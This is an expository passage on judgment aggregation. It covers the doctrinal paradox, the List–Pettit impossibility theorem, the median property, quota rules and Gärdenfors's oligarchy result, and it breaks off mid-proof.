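# Judgment aggregation as logic: preferences as propositions and voting rules as rules of inference

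## How a vote can be read as an inference

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions into judgments of its own. A proposition here is any sentence that a person can accept or reject. Courts face this task when a verdict depends on several findings, and so do hiring committees, company boards and expert panels. The subject began in legal theory and took its present mathematical form in 2002. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists now work on it too. Its method comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and its language comes from logic. A voting rule leads from what the members accept to what the group accepts, much as a rule of inference leads from premises to a conclusion. This comparison can mean several things, all of which appear in one small example.

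### Three judges and a contract

A court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Here p stands for "there was a valid contract" and q for "the defendant broke it". The law makes the defendant liable exactly when both are true, so a verdict of liability is p∧q ("p and q"). The judges vote as follows.

| | p | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
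| Judge 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Judge 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each judge's row is consistent, but the bottom row is not. A majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority accepts ¬(p∧q), the denial that both are true. These three propositions cannot all be true. The contradiction arises because different majorities accept p and q. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept q, and only judge 1 accepts both. This outcome is fairly rare. A judge's votes on p and q settle the vote on p∧q, so each judge has four consistent ways to vote, which makes 64 combinations for the three judges. Only six of these produce the contradiction, one for each way of assigning the three rows to the judges.

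The court has two obvious ways to reach a verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on p and on q, and the court infers the verdict from the two results; here it finds the defendant liable. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on the verdict, and here the defendant wins by two votes to one. The conclusion-based court respects each judge's final view, while the premise-based court can give reasons for its decision.

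The example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, though the literature often misdates it. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, for instance, places it in their first joint article, *Unpacking the Court* (1986). That article did separate "judgment aggregation" from "preference aggregation". It also argued that a court will treat like cases alike so long as each of its judges does, even if its decisions fit together poorly as a body of law. But Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that the article does not contain the contract case. Mongin traces the name "doctrinal paradox" to an article that Kornhauser published alone in 1992, and the contract case to a joint article of 1993. Kornhauser and Sager used the name for the clash between the two procedures. They held that neither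 procedure is always better, and that a court should choose between them deliberately when they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions that the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 had already noticed similar patterns.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the problem beyond the courtroom. He imagined workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious and the protection works, and their votes can fall into the same pattern as the judges'. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows the majority on every question risks an irrational set of views, and to be sure of avoiding this it must sometimes overrule a majority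 of its members. As Mongin (2018) observes in *Judgment Aggregation*, this shifted the focus from a conflict between two procedures to a contradiction within one set of propositions, which can be identified without sorting them into premises and conclusions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, then asked which voting rules avoid such contradictions. They developed a formal model and proved a first theorem, which rules out every method that shares a few basic features with majority voting.

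### Definitions

Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, sets out the definitions that most of the field now shares. The agenda is the set of propositions that the group must judge, and it contains the negation of each of its members. The court's agenda is

X = {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, p∧q, ¬(p∧q)},

where a double negation such as ¬¬p simply counts as p. A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or a group accepts. Judge 3 has the judgment set {¬p, q, ¬(p∧q)}. Accepting ¬p is a different thing from failing to accept p, because somebody who has no view on the contract accepts neither. A profile is a list of judgment sets, one for each member of the group, so the three judges' rows in the table form a profile (J₁, J₂, J₃). An aggregation rule is a function F from profiles to collective judgment sets. For a group of n members, majority voting is the rule

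F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {φ in X : more than n/2 of the members accept φ},

and for the court it gives {p, q, ¬(p∧q)}.

Three standards apply to each judge's judgment set and to the court's. A judgment set is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, which in ordinary propositional logic means that all its members can be true together. It is complete if it contains each proposition on the agenda or its negation. It is deductively closed if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from it. Each of the three judges' sets meets all three standards. The majority's set is complete but inconsistent, and it is not deductively closed because it lacks p∧q, which follows from p and q.

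A set that is both consistent and complete must be deductively closed. Suppose φ is on the agenda and follows from the set but is missing from it. Then the set must contain ¬φ to be complete, which makes it inconsistent. Without completeness, a consistent set need not be closed. The set {p, q}, taken alone, is consistent but not closed. If the court accepted only what all three judges accept, it would accept nothing in this case, and the empty set is consistent and closed but useless as a verdict. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use "consistent" in a weaker sense, for a set that never contains both a proposition and its negation. The majority's set is consistent in this sense. Its inconsistency appears only when three propositions are considered together, which is why List and Pettit also require deductive closure.

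The remaining definitions describe aggregation rules. For comparison, we use a second profile in which judge 3 changes one opinion and rejects q as well as p.

- Anonymity means that the rule treats all members alike. If judges 1 and 3 swap their judgment sets, the court's judgments stay as they were.
- Neutrality means that the rule treats all propositions alike: if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither. In the changed profile judge 1 is the only judge who accepts q and the only one who accepts p∧q, so a neutral rule gives these two the same fate.
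- Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition. The premise-based procedure violates it. Judge 1 alone accepts p∧q in both profiles, yet the court finds the defendant liable in the original one and not liable in the changed one, where q has lost its majority.
- Systematicity is independence together with the same voting method for every proposition. If the votes of judges 1 and 2 are enough for p, they are enough for any proposition on the agenda, in any profile.
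- Monotonicity means that extra support does no harm. If the court accepts p on the votes of judges 1 and 2, and judge 3 comes round to p, the court still accepts p.
- Unanimity means that the group accepts whatever every member accepts. One can write r for "the defendant is liable" and put the legal doctrine itself on the agenda as r↔(p∧q), "r if and only if both p and q". All three judges accept the doctrine, so the court must accept it too.

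Majority voting has all six properties. The premise-based procedure gives up independence and can also override a unanimous judgment, as a variant of the workplace example in List and Pettit's 2002 article shows. Three workers consider three premises: the danger is serious, the protection works, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three reject the pay sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so the premise-based procedure commits the workers to the sacrifice.

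How much one should mind losing these properties varies from one to the next. Mongin finds little to say for systematicity except that many voting rules have it. Independence has a better defence, because it protects the group from whoever draws up the agenda. Under an independent rule nobody can reverse the judgment on one proposition by adding or removing others. (The protection is partial, since a clever choice of the language in which to phrase the propositions can still influence the result.)

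Independence also lets us describe a rule more simply, by listing the winning coalitions for each proposition. A winning coalition is a set of members whose joint acceptance of the proposition makes the group accept it. In majority voting among three judges, the winning coalitions are each pair of judges and all three together.

### Preferences as propositions

Preferences fit into this framework if "x is better than y" is treated as a proposition, written x≻y. Each ordered pair of options has one such proposition, so three options a, b and c give six. Assuming no ties, exactly one of a≻b and b≻a is true, so b≻a is the negation of a≻b, and the same holds for the other pairs. The relation is also transitive, so a≻b and b≻c together entail a≻c, and likewise for the letters in any other order. Of the eight ways to decide the three pairs, six obey transitivity, and these are the six possible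 rankings of the options. The other two are cycles, such as a≻b, b≻c and c≻a. A ranking is therefore a consistent and complete judgment set.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered in 1785 that majority voting can combine individual rankings into a cycle. In Endriss's version of the example, Ann ranks a over b over c, Bob ranks c over a over b, and Chloé ranks b over c over a.

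| | a≻b | b≻c | a≻c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Bob | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Chloé | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each entry matches the corresponding entry in the court's table. The majority holds that a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a. By transitivity, the first two judgments entail that a is better than c, so the majority's judgment set is inconsistent. The logic behind the two tables differs a little. A judge who rejects either p or q has to reject p∧q, whereas a voter who ranks b first, a second and c third rejects a≻b but accepts a≻c. The contradiction is still of the same kind, because in both cases the majority accepts three propositions that cannot all be true, though any two of them can.

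This reading is close to Condorcet's own. According to Mongin, Condorcet treated a preference as the acceptance of some propositions and the rejection of others, and described the propositions that win a majority as an "inconsistent system". The French scholar Georges-Théodule Guilbaud revived the idea in 1952, long before the legal case appeared. List and Pettit show how to write any ranking as a set of propositions, but they find no obvious way to translate in the other direction, because a judgment set shows only which complete package of answers a judge thinks right, not how the judge would rank the other packages.

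Kornhauser and Sager would object to this translation. In their 1986 article they deny that preferences are simply judgments about personal matters. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken or has a reason to reconsider. But if one says that meat is healthier and the other says that fish is, at least one of them is wrong. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't undermine the translation, which requires each voter's preferences and the group's preferences to be consistent, but doesn't require Ann and Chloé to be disputing a fact about a and b.

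The distinction does matter when choosing a procedure. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care about the quality of the food, and Jane cares only about convenience. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. The bistro is around the corner. If the friends vote on which criterion should count, quality wins, and if they vote on which restaurant has better food, the rib restaurant wins. Yet Patricia and Jane, a majority, want to go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think it is clear that the friends should go there, and it is hard to disagree. Theorems about judgments carry over to preferences, but the case for making a group reason from its premises does not automatically carry over.

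### Rules of inference and sequents

A rule of inference lets us infer a conclusion of a certain form from premises of a certain form, whatever the sentences are about. Modus ponens, the best-known example, lets us infer ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". Conjunction introduction lets us infer φ∧ψ from φ and ψ. Both rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A proof is a series of steps, each applying a rule to premises or earlier results.

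A sequent is an expression of the form Γ ⊢ Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of propositions. It means that if all the premises in Γ are true, then at least one proposition in Δ is true, so a comma on the left works like "and" and a comma on the right works like "or". For example, p, q ⊢ p∧q means that p and q together entail their conjunction. Either side can be empty. The sequent p, ¬p ⊢ means that the premises cannot all be true, and ⊢ p, ¬p means that at least one of the two must be true. The logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced sequents in the 1930s, along with rules for deriving new sequents from existing ones. One of these rules, weakening, allows a proof to add unused premises, so from p, q ⊢ p∧q one may derive p, q, s ⊢ p∧q for any s.

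The three standards for judgment sets can all be stated in terms of sequents. A judgment set respects a sequent if, whenever it contains everything on the left, it contains something on the right. A set is consistent if it respects every valid sequent with an empty right side, complete if it respects ⊢ φ, ¬φ for each φ on the agenda, and deductively closed if it respects every valid sequent with a single proposition from the agenda on the right. The majority's judgment set in the court case respects ⊢ p, ¬p but not p, q ⊢ p∧q.

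The difference between a premise and a rule also affects what the judges vote on. List and Pettit treat the legal doctrine r↔(p∧q) as one more proposition, which the judges accept or reject along with the others. Mongin doubts that this is faithful to the law, where a doctrine may be closer to a command or a rule than to a statement. On that view, the judges use the doctrine to infer r from p and q rather than voting on it. Transitivity can likewise be either a sentence on the agenda that every voter accepts or a rule of the logic that allows a≻c to be inferred from a≻b and b≻c.

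### Four senses of aggregation as inference

The weakest way to connect voting with inference is to check whether the outcome of a vote respects the ordinary inference rules that each member respects. Majority voting passes this test whenever there is a single premise. For example, everybody who accepts p∧q accepts p, so p gets at least as many votes as p∧q. With two premises it can fail, because different majorities may support them. It can fail even for modus ponens, as in List's example of a government divided into three equal camps. Two thirds accept that the country can afford a budget deficit, two thirds accept that if it can, it should spend more on health care, and two thirds reject spending more on health care. Impossibility theorems such as List and Pettit's, and Kenneth Arrow's earlier one about preferences, show how few aggregation rules pass this test on every profile.

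A group might instead take the majority's judgments as they stand, contradictions included, and ask what it may reasonably conclude from them. Classical logic does not help here, because an inconsistent set entails everything. By List's definition, a set S entails φ if S together with ¬φ is inconsistent, and an inconsistent set stays inconsistent whatever is added to it. One more cautious approach, which computer scientists developed for merging conflicting databases, uses the largest consistent subsets of the pool. The court's pool {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} has three of these. From {p, q} the court can infer p∧q. From {p, ¬(p∧q)} it can infer ¬q, and from {q, ¬(p∧q)} it can infer ¬p. With these inferences added, each subset is the judgment set of one of the judges, so logic alone does not settle their disagreement. Pettit describes the same freedom as a choice between modus ponens, where the group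 keeps the premises and accepts the conclusion they entail, and modus tollens, where it keeps the conclusion and gives up a premise.

Voting can also come first and reasoning afterwards. The members vote only on certain chosen propositions, and the winners serve as axioms from which the group derives everything else. The premise-based procedure works like this, and List gives it a general form. Let Y be the part of the agenda chosen for voting and M the set of propositions that win a majority. The group then accepts

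{φ in X : M∩Y ⊢ φ},

that is, whatever on the agenda follows from the winners in Y. With Y = {p, ¬p, q, ¬q} the court's axioms are p and q, and it derives p∧q. No contradiction can arise, because p and q are logically independent and any combination of answers to them is consistent. The price is that a great deal depends on the choice of Y. If the judges vote on the verdict alone, the only axiom is ¬(p∧q), from which neither p nor q nor the negation of either follows, and the court has a verdict with no findings behind it.

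Finally, the vote may itself be a rule in a proof system. Write 1:φ for "judge 1 accepts φ", and C:φ for "the court accepts φ". Majority voting then includes the rule

from 1:φ and 2:φ, infer C:φ,

and a matching rule for each other pair of judges. Every winning coalition supplies one such rule, and several of the conditions on aggregation rules turn into facts about the form of the rules. Systematicity means that φ can stand for any proposition on the agenda. Anonymity means that one may exchange the judges' labels. Monotonicity is a relative of weakening: if the acceptances of judges 1 and 2 suffice to derive C:φ, adding 3:φ to the premises does not spoil the derivation.

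A voting rule is still an unusual inference rule, because its premises are about the judges and its conclusion is about the court. It also doesn't guarantee that φ is true, since two judges can be wrong together. Combining it with ordinary logic can lead to contradictions. From 1:p and 2:p the voting rule yields C:p, and from 1:q and 3:q it yields C:q. Conjunction introduction, applied to the court's own judgments, then gives C:(p∧q). But judges 2 and 3 both accept ¬(p∧q), so the voting rule also gives C:¬(p∧q). The court contradicts itself even though each judge is consistent and each of the four steps is acceptable on its own. To avoid this, a proof system that includes both voting and logic has to limit either the propositions to which the voting rule applies or what the court may infer from the results.

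## When majority voting stays consistent (2002–2007)

List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 shows that if the court must answer every question, it cannot rule out contradictions by changing the majority threshold or by adopting any other rule that treats members alike and propositions alike. Over the next five years, other researchers identified the agendas on which majority voting never leads to a contradiction, and calculated how large a majority is needed to avoid contradictions on the remaining agendas.

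### The theorem of List and Pettit

Take a group of at least two members whose agenda contains p, q, p∧q and their negations. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule for such a group meets all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets (a condition called universal domain).
- It satisfies anonymity.
- It satisfies systematicity.
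- Its collective judgment sets are always consistent and complete.

Their own statement adds deductive closure, because of their weaker definition of consistency.

The proof first shows that acceptance depends only on the number of supporters. By systematicity, the same coalitions win for every proposition, and by anonymity, coalitions of the same size have the same effect. With three judges, a rule is therefore defined by which numbers of supporters, from 0 to 3, lead to acceptance. For majority voting, these are 2 and 3. The theorem doesn't assume monotonicity, so it also covers perverse rules, such as one that accepts exactly those propositions that only a minority accepts.

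Any such rule produces a contradiction when applied to the three judges' votes. The propositions p, q and ¬(p∧q) have two supporters each, so the court accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, as under majority voting, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, as under the minority rule, it must accept ¬p, ¬q and p∧q by completeness, which is also a contradiction because p∧q entails p.

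The same argument works for any odd number of members n, given a suitable profile:

| Number of members | p | q | p∧q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (n−1)/2 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| (n−3)/2 | reject | reject | reject |

Here p has (n−1)/2 + 1 = (n+1)/2 supporters, and so does q. The members in the last three rows support ¬(p∧q), and there are 1 + 1 + (n−3)/2 = (n+1)/2 of them. In a court of nine, each of the three propositions has five supporters. The group again has to accept all of them or none, and either choice leads to a contradiction.

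A separate, simpler argument covers groups with an even number of members. If half the members accept p∧q and half reject it, then p∧q and ¬(p∧q) have equal support. Accepting both would be inconsistent, and accepting neither would be incomplete. This problem has little to do with logical connections between propositions. Endriss points out that a tie between p and ¬p causes it even on an agenda that contains only p, q and their negations. List and Pettit anticipated the suspicion that their theorem might only be about ties, but it also holds for groups with an odd number of members, where no proposition can tie with its negation.

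Letting the members submit incomplete or inconsistent judgment sets makes the task harder, because the rule would have to handle those profiles as well as the ones above. The task becomes possible if we give up either anonymity or systematicity. A court that always copies the judgments of judge 1 violates only anonymity, while one that ignores the votes and always announces the same consistent and complete judgment set violates only systematicity. Neither rule is a serious proposal, but they show that the theorem needs both conditions.

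### The median property

The theorem applies to agendas that contain a conjunction and both its parts. On the agenda {p, ¬p, q, ¬q}, majority voting among an odd number of members meets all of List and Pettit's conditions. Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments on the court's agenda, so the question is on which agendas it stays consistent.

The answer depends on the minimally inconsistent subsets of the agenda. A minimally inconsistent set is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one removes any one of its members. The court's agenda has six such subsets:

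{p, ¬p}, {q, ¬q}, {p∧q, ¬(p∧q)}, {¬p, p∧q}, {¬q, p∧q} and {p, q, ¬(p∧q)}.

An agenda has the median property if every minimally inconsistent subset of it has at most two members. The court's agenda lacks the property because the last set on the list has more than two.

In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, Nehring and Puppe proved that majority voting among an odd number of members, three or more, is consistent on every profile exactly when the agenda has the median property. They proved this while studying which voting methods give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. They wrote about properties of alternatives rather than propositions, and called a minimally inconsistent set a "critical family", but the mathematics applies directly to judgment aggregation.

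One direction of the proof relies on the fact that any two majorities share a member. Suppose the agenda has the median property but the majority's judgment set is inconsistent. Then that set contains a minimally inconsistent subset, which has one or two propositions because of the median property. If it has one, a majority has accepted a self-contradictory proposition, which no consistent person does. If it has two, φ and ψ, then more than half of the group accepts φ and more than half accepts ψ. These two majorities add up to more than n people, so at least one person accepts both φ and ψ, which is impossible because each person's judgment set is consistent.

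For the other direction, suppose the agenda has a minimally inconsistent subset Z with at least three members, φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and perhaps more. One can then construct a profile in which the majority accepts all of Z:

1. Remove φ₁ from Z. The rest is consistent, so there is a way for all of it to be true together. Let A₁ contain every proposition on the agenda that is true in that case. A₁ is a consistent and complete judgment set that contains all of Z except φ₁.
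2. Construct A₂ and A₃ in the same way, leaving out φ₂ and φ₃.
3. Divide the members into three camps of sizes as nearly equal as possible, and give the judgment sets A₁, A₂ and A₃ to one camp each.

Only the first camp rejects φ₁, only the second rejects φ₂, and only the third rejects φ₃. Everyone accepts the rest of Z. For odd n, each camp has fewer than half the members, so each proposition in Z has majority support.

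With Z = {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} and three members, this construction reproduces the example of the three judges. With the cycle {a≻b, b≻c, c≻a}, it reproduces the rankings of Ann, Bob and Chloé, so an agenda of rankings over three or more options never has the median property. With a set of four propositions, it reproduces Pettit's example of three workers who each reject a different premise and all reject the pay sacrifice.

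Groups with an even number of members behave in much the same way, except for the smallest ones. In a group of two, a majority means both members, so no contradiction can arise. In a group of four, one of the three camps has two members, and the proposition it rejects gets only two of the three votes it needs. So majority voting in a group of four is consistent even when the agenda has minimally inconsistent sets of three propositions, but not when it has such sets of four. Endriss presents the construction in lecture slides without this exception.

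The median property can also be stated in terms of inference. A minimally inconsistent set of three propositions gives inferences that need both of their two premises. For example, {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} gives p, q ⊢ p∧q and p, ¬(p∧q) ⊢ ¬q. An agenda with the median property has no such inferences. Whatever follows from a consistent set of propositions on the agenda either follows from one of them alone or is a logical truth. Majority voting always respects an inference from a single premise. Nehring and Puppe's theorem implies that majority voting is guaranteed to be consistent only on agendas where one premise is always enough.

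Nehring and Puppe's basic example of such an agenda is a line of numbers. Suppose a committee votes on whether its budget should be at least one million, at least two million and at least three million. These propositions are connected, since each entails the one before, but any contradiction involves just two judgments, such as "at least three" and "not at least two". If three members favour budgets of one, two and three million, a majority accepts "at least two" and rejects "at least three", so the committee arrives at two million, the median. The property's name comes from a more general version of this idea. One judgment set lies between two others if it contains everything that those two have in common. With three members, the majority accepts whatever any two of them agree on, so its judgment set, if consistent, lies between those of each pair of members.

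Another of their examples shows that the consistency of majority voting can depend on whether a group treats a constraint as a rule of inference or as one more premise. The member states of the European Union must choose which issues they will decide by majority in future. Suppose they cannot decide defence policy (d) this way without also deciding foreign policy (f) this way. If this link is part of the logic, the pair {d, ¬f} is inconsistent, and the median property holds. If "if d then f" is instead on the agenda, as a proposition that a state may reject, then {d, d→f, ¬f} is a minimally inconsistent set of three, and majority voting can be inconsistent.

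### Profiles on which majorities agree

Even without the median property, many profiles cause no trouble. List and Pettit describe one class of them, which List had identified in 2001. The profile is "unidimensionally aligned" if one can arrange the members in a row so that, for each proposition, all its supporters stand on one side and all its opponents on the other. Five judges might divide like this:

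| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| q | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| p∧q | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The majority accepts p, ¬q and ¬(p∧q), which is C's judgment set. With an odd number of members, the majority on each proposition must include the median member, so the group always adopts that member's judgments, which are consistent.

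Endriss reports a less demanding condition that Dietrich and List published in 2010. Majority voting stays consistent if each minimally inconsistent set (apart from single contradictions) contains two propositions that no member accepts together. If every proposition in the set had a majority, the majorities for those two would share a member, who would accept both. Among the five judges, nobody accepts both p and q, but in the original court of three, every pair from {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} has a judge who accepts both.

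List and Pettit suggest that discussion might align a group's views in this way, but they don't assume it will, and a court cannot count on it. Such conditions explain why contradictions are often absent, but they don't guarantee consistency before the votes are in.

### How large a majority is enough

A group that wants a guarantee can demand more votes. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, studied rules that accept a proposition when its supporters reach a fixed number, the quota. If the quota m is the same for every proposition, the rule is

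Fₘ(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {φ in X : at least m members accept φ}.

Let k be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent subset of the agenda. Dietrich and List proved that this rule is consistent on every profile exactly when

m > n − n/k.

Counting rejections shows that such a quota is enough. Suppose the group accepts every proposition in some minimally inconsistent set Z, which contains at most k propositions. Each proposition has at least m supporters, so at most n − m members reject it, and there are at most k(n − m) rejections in total. But no member can consistently accept all of Z, so each of the n members rejects at least one proposition in it, and there are at least n rejections. Hence n ≤ k(n − m), so m ≤ n − n/k. A quota above n − n/k therefore prevents the group from accepting all of Z.

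A lower quota does not guarantee consistency. Suppose m ≤ n − n/k, and each member rejects exactly one proposition in a minimally inconsistent set of size k and accepts the rest. Since k(n − m) is at least n, the rejections can be spread so that no proposition receives more than n − m. Every proposition in the set then has at least m supporters, so the group accepts them all and its judgments are inconsistent.

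Take a court of nine judges with the usual agenda, so n = 9 and k = 3. The bound is 9 − 9/3 = 6, and the quota must exceed it, so the court needs seven votes. With a quota of seven, at most two judges can reject each of p, q and ¬(p∧q) if the court is to accept all three. That allows six rejections at most, but nine judges must each reject something. With a quota of six the numbers just fit:

| | p | q | ¬(p∧q) |
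|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | accept | accept | reject |
| Three judges | accept | reject | accept |
| Three judges | reject | accept | accept |
| Votes in favour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A two-thirds majority thus accepts the same contradiction as a simple majority. Requiring seven votes prevents the contradiction but makes the judgments incomplete, since on this profile the court would accept nothing.

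The required quota rises with the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. For nine members it grows as follows.

| k | n − n/k | Votes needed out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 7 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 8 | 7.875 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |

From k = 9 onwards, only unanimity guarantees consistency. The row for k = 2 is simple majority voting on an agenda with the median property, so the quota bound includes Nehring and Puppe's result for majorities as a special case. The bound also explains the exception in groups of four, because a majority there is three votes, more than 4 − 4/3 (about 2.67).

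List and Pettit's 2002 article had already given a sufficient quota, taken from List's doctoral thesis. It has the same form but uses the number of propositions on the agenda, counting each proposition and its negation as one, instead of the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. Both numbers are three for the court, but they differ for preferences. Four options give six pairs to compare, so a group of 100 voters would need 84 votes by the older bound. The longest possible cycle among four options has only four steps, so 76 votes are enough by Dietrich and List's bound. Dietrich and List note that Craven in 1971, and Ferejohn and Grether in 1974, had already found the same quota for avoiding preference cycles. Dietrich and List's theorem explains why the 1970s formula uses the number of options, which is the length of the longest possible cycle.

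Counting works here because every member's vote has the same weight. Nehring and Puppe have a more general condition, the Intersection Property, for rules that may give some members more power than others. It applies when adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The rule is consistent exactly when, for every minimally inconsistent set and every choice of one winning coalition per proposition in it, the chosen coalitions have at least one member in common. If they do, the group can never accept the whole set, because the common member would have to accept all of it. If some choice of coalitions has no common member, then every member is outside at least one of them. Suppose each member rejects one proposition whose chosen coalition excludes them and accepts the rest of the set. Every chosen coalition then supports its proposition unanimously, and the group accepts a contradiction.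 Two majorities always have a member in common, but three may not, and this is the only reason the court's majority judgments are inconsistent.

### Giving up systematicity

Systematicity is the most criticized of List and Pettit's conditions. The legal theorist Bruce Chapman objected soon after the theorem appeared that it is too strong a demand on reasoned judgments. His objection has a good case behind it, because a verdict rests on findings, and a court may reasonably decide the verdict differently from the findings. Systematicity also requires as many votes to accept a proposition as to accept its negation, which rules out a burden of proof. Dietrich and List mention that many bodies require more votes to amend a constitution than to pass an ordinary law. List and Pettit called the condition "undeniably" demanding, but defended it as a way of treating all propositions even-handedly.

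The natural replacement is independence, which lets each proposition have a voting method of its own. To see what this changes, give each proposition φ its own quota m(φ). Counting rejections as before, Dietrich and List show that the rule is consistent exactly when, for every minimally inconsistent set Z on the agenda,

the sum of m(φ) over all φ in Z is greater than n(|Z| − 1),

where |Z| is the number of propositions in Z. For the group to accept exactly one of φ and ¬φ on every profile, their quotas must also satisfy m(φ) + m(¬φ) = n + 1. For the court's agenda, these conditions reduce to three inequalities:

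- m(p∧q) ≥ m(p), from the set {¬p, p∧q};
- m(p∧q) ≥ m(q), from the set {¬q, p∧q};
- m(p∧q) ≤ m(p) + m(q) − n, from the set {p, q, ¬(p∧q)}.

Combining the first and third gives m(q) ≥ n, and combining the second and third gives m(p) ≥ n. No quota can exceed n, so p, q and p∧q all require unanimity, and a single vote is enough for each of their negations.

So there is a rule for the court that satisfies anonymity and independence and always gives consistent and complete judgments. List and Pettit's theorem is false for the agenda on which they proved it if independence replaces systematicity. The rule also treats propositions of the same grammatical form alike, with one quota for p and q and another for ¬p and ¬q. List and Pettit had left open whether their theorem still holds if systematicity applies only among propositions of the same form, and this rule shows that it does not for the court's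 agenda.

This rule is a poor solution, though. With the three judges, the court would find no contract and no breach, although two of the three believe the opposite on each point. Such a rule might suit a criminal jury, where any doubt should favour the accused, but hardly a dispute between two businesses. Dietrich and List derive the rule for a different example, a government deciding whether a country has weapons of mass destruction (a), whether to take action against it (b), and whether the weapons would justify the action (a→b). The negation of a→b is equivalent to a∧¬b, so this agenda has the same structure as the court's. The government would need unanimity to conclude that the weapons exist, but one vote in favour would be enough for it to decide on action. Dietrich and List call the rule "questionable", which seems too mild.

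On other agendas even this way out disappears. Replace a→b by a↔b, "take action if and only if the country has the weapons". There are now four minimally inconsistent sets of three, two of which contain a↔b: {a, ¬b, a↔b} and {¬a, b, a↔b}. Their quotas must add up to more than 2n in each case, so to more than 4n together. The quotas for a and ¬a add up to n + 1, and so do those for b and ¬b, which leaves

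2(n + 1) + 2m(a↔b) > 4n.

Hence m(a↔b) is greater than n − 1, so it must be n. The same argument applied to the other two sets, {a, b, ¬(a↔b)} and {¬a, ¬b, ¬(a↔b)}, shows that ¬(a↔b) also needs n votes. But the two quotas should add up to n + 1, and 2n is more than that in any group of two or more, so no choice of quotas works.

Replacing systematicity with independence, a weaker condition, therefore makes the agenda's logical structure matter more. Mongin lists theorems by Pauly and van Hees, Dietrich, Nehring and Puppe, and himself that assume only independence. These theorems require agendas with richer logical connections than the court's.

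The impossibility also depends on the choice of logic. Dietrich and List remark that one can read "take action if and only if the country has the weapons" as a claim about what would be right in other circumstances too, not just about whether a and b are actually true. On that reading, somebody can accept both a and b, or reject both, and still deny the principle. The two sets that contain the negation of a↔b are then consistent, and the impossibility goes away. The remaining inequalities allow an odd-sized government to decide a and b by simple majority and to adopt the principle only if everyone accepts it. No contradiction can arise, because when everyone accepts the principle, the same members accept a and b, so both propositions pass or both fail.

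## What logical closure demands of voting rules (2006–2008)

List and Pettit's theorem assumes completeness, meaning that the group answers every question on its agenda. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University, called this a "strong and unnatural assumption" in *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences* (2006). If nobody on a committee has a view about x, the committee has no reason to settle on either x or ¬x. Gärdenfors attributed the impossibility theorems to completeness and required only that the group's judgments be consistent and deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. It remains to determine which voting rules meet these two requirements when a group need not answer every question.

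### Gärdenfors's theorem

The members may abstain too. Each submits a consistent and deductively closed judgment set, which need not be complete. The rule must meet four conditions:

- It gives a result for every profile of such judgment sets.
- It satisfies unanimity.
- Its collective judgment sets are always consistent and deductively closed.
- The group's judgment on x depends only on which members accept x and which accept ¬x. This is weaker than independence, because it allows the group to drop x when members who had no opinion turn against it.

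The agenda must also be rich. It must contain every proposition built from its members with "not", "and" and "or". For each x that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction, it must also contain a y that is logically independent of x, meaning that neither y nor ¬y entails x or ¬x.

Oligarchies meet all these conditions. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly what every member of a fixed set J, the oligarchs, accepts. If φ follows from propositions that all the oligarchs accept, then each of them accepts φ too, and so does the group. Gärdenfors proved that hardly any other rules meet the conditions when the group is finite.

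The main step of the proof concerns two winning coalitions, A and B. (Here a coalition counts as winning only if it wins for every proposition.) Gärdenfors shows that A∩B, the set of members who belong to both, must also win:

1. Suppose that everyone in A∩B accepts some proposition x. We need to show that the group accepts x.
2. Take a y that is independent of x. Leave all opinions on x and ¬x as they are, but change the opinions on y so that the members of A outside B accept y, and the members of B outside A accept ¬y.
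3. Now everyone in A accepts y∨x ("y or x"), some because they accept x and the others because they accept y. Since A wins, the group accepts y∨x.
4. In the same way, everyone in B accepts ¬y∨x, so the group accepts that too.
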